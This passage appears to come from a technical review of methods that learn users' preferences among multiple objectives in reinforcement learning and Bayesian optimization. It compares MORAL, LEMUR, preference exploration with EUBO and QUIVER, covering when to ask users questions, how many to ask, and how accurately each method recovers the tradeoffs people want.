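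The second test, Delivery, is harder. The agent has 50 steps on a larger grid to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and it can break vases by stepping on them. One simulated expert demonstrates helping and another demonstrates cleaning, and both avoid the vases. Each simulated user wants a particular ratio, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. Most policies came close to the requested ratio after 25 questions, even though a preference for a ratio isn't a weighted sum.

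However, each user needed a separate run of 8 million steps. The researchers tried all 25 different ratios that can be made from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Covering them all takes about 200 million steps, not counting the training on demonstrations. Interactive selection had the same disadvantage in the worked example with several users.

Changing the weights can't reverse a preference that all the learned rewards share. In another test, the simulated user chose the recording with more broken vases every time, but on average over three training runs, the agent still learned to break fewer. Both experts had avoided vases, so both learned rewards favored avoiding them, and no mixture of the two could favor breaking them. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against a malicious user, but it also limits an honest one. If every expert had the same bad habit, such as blocking a doorway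 while cleaning, the user's comparisons could not remove it.

### LEMUR: objectives during training, tradeoff afterwards

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, learn from several teachers who want different things. A teacher here is a person who answers questions about an objective, and may or may not be a user who later chooses a policy. LEMUR treats satisfying each teacher as a separate objective. It has three stages:

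1. The agent explores without any task. It earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has seen before, and the program stores between 50,000 and 100,000 steps of this behavior.
2. The program shows each teacher pairs of short clips, usually 50 steps long, and asks which is better. It trains a separate reward model on each teacher's answers.
3. Six policies train on different weighted sums of the teachers' rewards. They share their stored experience, so each can learn from what the others have done.

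Stages 2 and 3 then alternate. After each round of questions, the program recalculates the rewards of all stored steps with the updated models, so the policies don't keep learning from outdated rewards.

The weights between teachers start out evenly spaced, and the program adjusts them according to how the policies are spread along the front. It never infers them from the teachers' answers. At the end, each user chooses whichever of the six policies suits them best. The choice of tradeoff is therefore a posteriori, even though people answer questions throughout training.

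The six policies cover only tradeoffs between the teachers' preferences. On the Cheetah robot, one simulated teacher gives speed a weight of 0.6 and saving energy a weight of 0.4, and the other reverses them. Any mixture of these two gives speed a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A new user who gives speed a weight of 0.9 falls outside that range, so the six policies may not include a good one for them.

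### How close LEMUR comes to the true rewards

Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with an oracle, the same training procedure using the teachers' true rewards. They made the teachers disagree more or less strongly by changing their weights:

| Robot | Disagreement | LEMUR's return compared with the oracle's |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Standard | equal or slightly higher |
| Cheetah | Stronger (two levels) | within 10% |
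| Hopper | Standard | 81–87% |
| Hopper | Stronger | 86–97% |

Learning the rewards lowered returns by less than a fifth, and stronger disagreement did not consistently lower them further. LEMUR also stayed close to the oracle with three and four teachers on Cheetah.

Two simpler methods did much worse. One trained a single reward model on all the teachers' answers. The other learned a reward for each teacher but trained one policy on the average of those rewards. Neither made much progress on any of the four tasks, which Adikari and colleagues attribute to combining conflicting feedback into one number.

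Conflict between the teachers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On Cheetah, the two teachers' weights average to 0.5 and 0.5, a reasonable compromise. On the quarter circle from the worked example, either teacher would lose only about 2% under the best policy for equal weights. A policy that barely improves in training must have some other problem. LEMUR also had a scoring advantage because each teacher's result was the best recent return from any of its six policies, while the simpler methods had only one policy each.

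LEMUR's results were more mixed against a stronger method. For this comparison, Adikari and colleagues adapted the preference-based method by Mu and others, described below, which also produces a set of policies. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly higher on Hopper (3.67 million against 2.27 million), but the differences on the other three tasks were within the variation between runs. LEMUR's reward models were also much more accurate on Hopper, where the rank correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.95, against 0.51 for the adapted method. On Cheetah, the two correlations were almost equal.

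The researchers also tested whether merging two policies, as developers do with language models, could replace LEMUR's set of policies. They trained one Cheetah policy for each teacher and took weighted averages of the two policies' parameters. The first teacher's return was 820 with equal coefficients, but more than 2,300 with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, whichever policy got the larger one. Merging therefore failed at equal coefficients, where a compromise was most needed. This fits the earlier finding that merging works best for models that start from the same pretrained network.

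### How many questions LEMUR needs

On Cheetah, each simulated teacher normally answered 3,900 questions. Adikari and colleagues varied the number from 260 to 5,200. More answers made learning faster and improved the final returns, but 260 per teacher were enough to learn policies that performed adequately on both objectives. Performance also remained reasonable when up to 15% of the answers were wrong.

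In a small test with people, the researchers themselves acted as the two teachers. One preferred fast running and the other calm movement with little effort. Each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes, less than nine seconds per question. At nine seconds each, 260 questions would take about 40 minutes and 3,900 almost 10 hours. The resulting policy visibly combined the two styles, but the researchers didn't measure how satisfied each teacher was. They describe the test as a proof of concept, since they already knew the task and the method.

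By comparison, MORAL asks very few questions (25), but its user only has to settle two or three weights, while LEMUR's teachers have to convey what good behavior is in every situation the robot encounters. MORAL gets that information from demonstrations, which require someone who can perform the task. Few people could demonstrate how a one-legged robot should hop, but many could say which of two hops looks better.

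### Early answers about later behavior

LEMUR takes all its clips from the exploration in stage 1, by default at random, so the policies trained in stage 3 don't affect what the teachers see. Developers could therefore ask every question right after the exploration, before training any policy for the task. Spreading the questions over training lets the policies start learning sooner, but it doesn't let the teachers react to what those policies do.

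Varied exploration avoids the problem in MORAL, where a policy that always crawls produces only recordings of crawling. It may also explain why choosing questions carefully mattered less for LEMUR, where picking the clips the reward model was most uncertain about brought only a modest gain over picking at random. Clip length mattered more. With 300 questions per teacher, single-step clips gave faster progress at first, but 50-step clips led to better final policies.

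The disadvantage is that the reward model must score skilled behavior after being trained on comparisons of aimless behavior. If a trained robot finds a fast but damaging way to run that never appeared during exploration, no teacher will have seen it, and asking more questions about the old clips won't help. Developers could reduce this risk by adding recordings from the latest policies to the pool of clips.

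MORAL's rewards are at greater risk because they stay fixed throughout the second stage. When Peschl and colleagues trained new policies on the learned rewards, performance dropped, which they take as a sign that the rewards depended on the behavior of the original imitating policies. When Adikari and colleagues tested MORAL on Hopper, its returns rose until about halfway through training and then fell steadily. They attribute the decline to fixed rewards becoming unreliable as the policy moves away from the demonstrations.

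### Comparisons under stated weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also learn the objectives from comparisons and aim for the whole front. Their method is different from PBMORL, despite the similar name. A teacher sees two clips and a set of weights, and says which clip is better under those weights. For example, the teacher might judge which of two drives is better if speed counts for 0.7 and safety for 0.3. The program learns one reward vector from the answers and uses it to train a weight-conditioned policy with envelope Q-learning. Users choose their own weights after training.

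Telling people which weights to use when they compare behaviors makes each answer more informative. For example, if all the weight is on safety, the answer is about safety alone. Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher's comparisons under any choice of weights are enough to find the whole convex part of the Pareto front. Comparisons on each objective separately are enough to find the rest as well, because they show which policies dominate others.

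These questions are very demanding, however. People often struggle to state their own weights, and here they have to judge as if they held somebody else's. Each round of feedback requires 300 comparisons under each of 10 sets of weights, or 3,000 answers. At nine seconds per answer, a round would take seven and a half hours, and training includes many rounds. In the experiments, a program calculated the answers from the true rewards.

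LEMUR's standard version also states weights in its questions, but keeps them close to the teacher's own. If a teacher's weight on speed is 0.6, the weight in a typical question is between about 0.5 and 0.7. A version that never mentions weights still learned good compromises, with somewhat lower returns.

Mu and colleagues' method, trained with a simulated teacher, performed about as well as envelope Q-learning with the true rewards on most benchmark tasks. On a simulated highway, it did better than training with the true rewards in both average utility and hypervolume. In an energy storage task, it had higher average utility and a similar hypervolume. The simulated teacher's answers came from the true rewards, so they couldn't add information about what was wanted. The learned rewards probably did better because they were easier to train on, though Mu and colleagues argue that preferences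 guide learning more flexibly in complex systems.

### A wrong objective and a wrong weight

"Asking during training" can therefore mean asking what the objectives are, as in LEMUR, or how much each one counts, as in MORAL. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) similarly distinguishes "misweighting", where a reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance, from cases where the reward uses the wrong measure for a concept.

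The quarter circle shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the program learns the first reward correctly but learns the second as its true value plus half of the first. This could happen if the clips a teacher preferred also tended to score well on the first objective. Training with equal weights then leads to the policy at 33.7° instead of 45°, and training with all the weight on the second reward leads to 63.4° instead of 90°. Training with all the weight on the first reward still leads to 0°, because it ignores the second reward.

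A user who cares only about the second objective loses at least 10.6%, however accurately they answer questions about weights, because no weights produce a policy beyond 63.4°. Developers can't detect this problem by measuring with the learned reward, which gives the 63.4° policy 1.12 on the second objective and would give the missing 90° policy only 1. To notice the error, somebody has to watch the behavior or measure the outcome in another way.

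A mistake about weights does less damage if the objectives are right and the developers have a set of policies, because the user can then switch to another policy without further training, as in the worked example. MORAL trains only one policy, so correcting the weights takes more training, but the rewards remain usable.

Even perfect answers may not determine the objectives. In the model that Drago and colleagues use for comparisons without stated weights, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences between the two recordings and on how widely those differences vary across objectives. For example, one recording might be better than the other by 2 on one objective and worse by 1 on each of two others. The probabilities of the answers would be the same if it were better by 1.73 on the first objective, worse by 1.73 on the second and equal on the third.

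With two objectives, users' answers leave open only which objective is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. Training on any of these sets still finds the best policy for a user who weights all the true objectives equally. For more uneven weights, the policies are guaranteed to be approximately Pareto-optimal if there are three objectives, but there is no such guarantee with four or more. Stating weights in the questions, as Mu and colleagues do, should resolve the ambiguity but makes the questions harder to answer.

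Corrections to an objective also take more work the later they come. LEMUR can recalculate the rewards of its stored experience after a new answer, so the agent doesn't have to gather all its data again. But every policy that gives weight to the corrected objective still needs further training. Questions about the objectives therefore have to come early enough to leave time for this retraining, although questions about the tradeoff can wait until a set of policies is finished.

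## Alternating sessions of questions and batches of experiments

Developers can ask users about the tradeoff before solutions are finished if they can predict what those solutions will achieve. In *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) ask users about such predictions. Their method optimizes designs, such as the dimensions of a car cab or the settings of a website, and involves no reinforcement learning. An expensive experiment takes the place of a training run.

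Bayesian optimization finds a good design with few experiments. A statistical model predicts the result of each possible design and how uncertain that prediction is, and a program uses these predictions to choose the next experiment. Lin and colleagues add what they call preference exploration, sessions in which the user compares outcomes.

### Two models and a schedule

A design x is a short list of numbers. For example, data scientists at Meta tuned between 4 and 11 settings that control how a recommender system ranks items. An experiment measures several outcomes of a design, which correspond to the entries of a return vector.

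The program keeps two models, both Gaussian processes like the utility model in PBMORL. One predicts the outcomes f(x) of a design x and learns from experiments. The other predicts the utility u(y) of an outcome vector y and learns from the user's answers. The predicted utility of a design is u(f(x)). The utility model doesn't assume that utility is a weighted sum of the outcomes or that more of an outcome is always better, so it can represent the preferences of a user who wants a material that is neither too stiff nor too flexible.

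In most of the tests, the schedule was:

1. The program tests 32 designs spread over the whole range of possibilities.
2. The user answers 25 comparisons in one short, uninterrupted session. Each question can depend on the answers so far.
3. The program tests 16 new designs in parallel. It picks the batch whose best member should improve most on the best utility so far, averaged over the uncertainty in both models.
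4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat twice, for a total of 75 questions and 80 experiments.
5. The user sees the outcomes of all the experiments and picks a design.

Because the user chooses at the end, a poor utility model can waste experiments but can't force a bad design on the user.

The numbers of questions come from five pilot studies at Meta. Participants took an average of 8 to 13 seconds per comparison, so 75 comparisons would take 10 to 16 minutes. About 10% of their answers were wrong, and the simulated users in the tests made mistakes at the same rate.

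### Asking about predicted outcomes

The utility model takes only outcomes as input, so the user can compare outcomes that no experiment has yet produced. Learning that the user prefers y₁ to y₂ is informative regardless of which design produces them, or whether any design does. The user can therefore choose between two good outcomes while every tested design is still mediocre. In PBMORL, by contrast, early questions can only compare half-trained policies.

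It is difficult to ask about outcomes that some design might actually achieve. For each question, the program draws a random version of the outcome function that fits the experiments so far, treats the outcomes in that version as attainable, and shows the user two of them. The versions differ widely at first and become more alike as experiments accumulate.

Lin and colleagues also tried picking outcomes anywhere between each measure's lowest and highest possible values. Many of these combinations were impossible, and asking about them made the program progressively worse at identifying the best design.

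Even a plausible predicted outcome may be unattainable. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, object that users will be disappointed to learn that an option they chose doesn't exist, so they show only outcomes that experiments have produced. Restricting Lin and colleagues' method to observed outcomes made it perform worse. However, Wang and colleagues' own utility model, which assumes that improving an outcome never lowers utility, did better with observed outcomes than Lin and colleagues' did with predicted ones, so predicted outcomes are helpful but not essential. Wang and colleagues' schedule is more demanding for users, who make 10 or 20 comparisons at the start and then have to remain available to answer one question per experiment.

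### Choosing questions that affect the decision

Suppose a hospital is designing a robot, and the two most promising designs are a fast one and an economical one. The user values one of them at 10 and the other at 4, but the program doesn't know which is which. If it chooses without asking, the expected utility is 7. If it asks, the user gets 10, so the question is worth 3.

Now suppose there are also two poor designs, one worth 3 to the user and the other 1, and that the user's choice between them reveals nothing about the good designs. The user's answer is just as uncertain as before, but asking for it is worth nothing because the hospital would never build either poor design.

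Lin and colleagues choose the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[ max( u(y₁), u(y₂) ) ]

Here E is the average over the utility functions that the model considers possible. The score is 10 for the good pair and 3 for the poor one. This score is quick to calculate because the program doesn't have to work out which design it would choose after each possible answer. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the attainable outcomes are known and the user makes no mistakes, a pair with the highest EUBO also gives the largest expected improvement in the final choice. If the user misjudges utilities by random errors of size λ, the value of the question falls short of the error-free maximum by at most about 0.43λ.

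An alternative is to ask whichever question reveals most about the utility function as a whole. In simulations with a single session, this did slightly worse than EUBO when both used predicted outcomes. Random questions were no better than EUBO on any test problem.

### One session against three

Interrupting the user several times is burdensome, so Lin and colleagues tested whether one session of questions would be enough. They ran the first batch of experiments, asked all 75 questions, and ran the other three batches without further input. The test problems included car crash safety, with 5 design settings and 3 outcomes, and car cab design, with 7 settings and 9 outcomes. They paired four such problems with different utility functions and repeated each test 30 times.

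For the methods with separate outcome and utility models, the best utility did not differ statistically between one session and three. In the plotted averages, three sessions were marginally better than one when the program used EUBO, but one was better for the strategies that aimed to learn the whole utility function.

By contrast, an older approach, preferential Bayesian optimization, benefited greatly from several sessions. It predicts utility directly from the design, and users answer questions only about observed outcomes. With only one session, it made little progress after the second batch of experiments, probably because the user had been able to compare only the mediocre designs from the first batch.

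This is good evidence that one session can be enough, but the session wasn't especially early. It came after 40% of the experiments (32 of 80, or 16 of 40 in the crash-safety problem), whereas PBMORL's seeding phase takes 5% of training on the robot tasks. The simulated users also had fixed preferences, which 75 questions may have been more than enough to learn. But after a single session, the program can run experiments one at a time and learn from each, an advantage the test didn't use because Lin and colleagues kept the same batches to make the comparison fair.

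Users' priorities may not be stable. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) models a user who may follow any of several sets of priorities. Some of the method's questions identify which set applies, and others refine the weights within it. A program that asked questions in only one session could not detect a later switch to another set.

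### Approximating the front and choosing at the end

Lin and colleagues also tested qNParEGO, which spreads its experiments along the front without asking any questions. EUBO found designs with higher utility than qNParEGO did in the same number of experiments. The researchers scored each method by its best tested design, so the result doesn't depend on how well the user could search a long list at the end. Wang and colleagues' method also outperformed qNParEGO and a second front-approximating method.

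*Single Interaction Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Branke and colleagues, 2022) tests timing more directly. The user chooses only once, either from the tested designs after 100 experiments or earlier from a predicted front. If the user chooses early, the program uses the remaining experiments to look for the chosen outcome or something better, then recommends a single design.

On all four test problems, asking at any of a broad range of earlier times gave significantly better results than asking at the end. On one problem, whose front is in two separate pieces, asking after 80 experiments was almost as good as doubling the budget to 200 and asking at the end. But on that problem, asking very early was substantially worse than waiting, because the predicted front was inaccurate. When the researchers instead gave the program the user's exact utility function, the earliest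 time was always best. This shows that the harm came from learning the wrong preferences, not from steering the experiments early.

The benefit also depended on the number of experiments. With 20, the predictions were too poor for an early choice to help much. With 200, the tested designs already covered the front well, and an early choice helped only slightly, and only on some problems.

A wrong assumption about utility also reduced the benefit of asking early. Ungredda and colleagues simulated users whose utility was a weighted sum, while the program assumed a Tchebycheff function. On two of the four problems, asking early was then never significantly better than asking at the end. When the program allowed for both kinds of utility, asking early had an advantage on all four problems, though a smaller one than with the correct assumption.

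Searches guided by a learned utility function can also return a design that a nearby one dominates, as Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) point out in *User-Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality*. One safeguard is to keep searching outside the preferred region. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), the user narrows the acceptable range for each objective round by round, while a separate check searches for good regions the user may have overlooked.

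### Letting the program decide when to ask

Most interactive methods fix the schedule in advance. In *Multi-Attribute Bayesian Optimization With Interactive Preference Learning* (2019), a predecessor of Lin and colleagues' method, the user compares one random pair of tested designs before each experiment. One method in Heidari, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues' *Data-Efficient Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization Using ParEGO* (2025) has a setting for the number of experiments between interactions, but the tests always used five.

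Ungredda and Branke (2023), in *When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, compared schedules under a shared budget of 30 units, with each question or experiment using one unit. At every step, their program estimates the value of the best available question and the best available experiment, then chooses the more valuable one. They compared this approach with asking questions at regular intervals and with saving questions for the end.

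With randomly chosen pairs, asking at regular intervals was only slightly better than asking at the end. Choosing the pairs well mattered more. The adaptive program matched or beat the best fixed schedule in nearly every case, without anyone having to set the number of questions. It asked about four questions when the front was narrow and more when it was wide. Ungredda and Branke didn't test asking well-chosen questions only at the end, which might have worked almost as well. They also counted a question the same as an experiment, which is unrealistic for the data scientists at Meta, who answered a question in about ten seconds.

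Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, uses more realistic costs with an evolutionary search. The budget is 500 units, an experiment costs 5 and a comparison costs 1. For 1.15 units, the program can instead ask how much one outcome would have to change to make two options equally good. The table shows the average loss in utility on the two harder problems:

| Strategy | Experiments | Questions | Loss, WFG4 | Loss, WFG9 |
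|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | about 100 | 0 | 2.43 | 3.77 |
| One type of question | about 20 | 347–400 | 2.24 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive (QUIVER) | about 92 | 36 | 2.14 | 2.82 |

Combining a few dozen questions with many experiments gave the best average results. But each average comes from only five runs, and on WFG9 the results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. The strategy without questions is also a weak substitute for asking afterwards, because it recommends the best design for equal weights and never lets the user choose. Burnat describes a fixed schedule as another baseline but leaves it out of the results table.

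QUIVER asked an average of 36 questions on each of the four test problems, whether easy or hard. The program changed the mix of question types to suit the problem, but hardly changed how it divided the budget between questions and experiments. It did respond to fatigue: when each adjustment question made later ones use more of the budget, the total number of questions on an easy problem fell from 159 to 70, and the loss rose from 0 to 0.14.

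In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) search for informative scenarios in which to test autonomous systems, with a language model standing in for the user. They argue against learning about outcomes and preferences separately, because outcomes shape the user's judgments, which in turn determine which outcomes are worth exploring. They therefore give each pair of scenarios a single score that combines how much the pair would reveal about the outcomes and the user's preferences with its predicted utility.

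### What policy learning would need

To use this scheme in reinforcement learning, developers would need a model that can predict the returns of policies they haven't trained. This is most realistic when a few numbers describe the policy, as with the ranking policies at Meta. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied a related method to designing a driving policy in simulation. A deep network has far too many parameters to use as inputs to such a model, but developers could treat the objective weights used in training as the design and predict the return vector from them.

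This would work well on the quarter circle from the worked example. A quadratic curve fitted to the returns at 0°, 45° and 90° gives a predicted return of about (0.91, 0.41) for the policy at 22.5°, close to the true return of (0.92, 0.38). The developers could ask all their questions after three training runs and then train one more policy, so they would need only four runs however many answers they collected.

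The prediction can fail, as it does for the hospital robot. Training with a weight of 0.5 on deliveries gives Crawl, and training with 0.8 gives Sprint. A smooth model would predict about 25 deliveries for 50 points of battery at a weight of 0.65, but training with that weight gives Crawl again. A user who preferred the predicted outcome to both real policies would send the developers looking for a policy that doesn't exist. For the prediction to work, the returns therefore have to change smoothly with the weights, which Kubo and colleagues prove for one utility function under certain conditions. Training runs with the same weights would also have to give similar returns, and each run would have to be nearly complete, unless the model could predict final returns from partial training. PGMORL already makes a limited prediction of this kind when it estimates which directions of training will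 extend the front.

The number of runs could also be an obstacle. Lin and colleagues ran 16 or 32 experiments before the first question, while nine training runs are enough for a front on the quarter circle with a worst loss of 0.5%. An experiment only measures a design, which may be bad, whereas a training run also improves the policy for its weights. With two objectives, developers may therefore have a good front before they have enough data to start the scheme. With six objectives, even a coarse grid of weights requires 252 policies, so a model that predicted well from 32 could save a lot of training. Developers could test this on an existing front by fitting the model to some of the policies and comparing its predictions with the returns of the rest.
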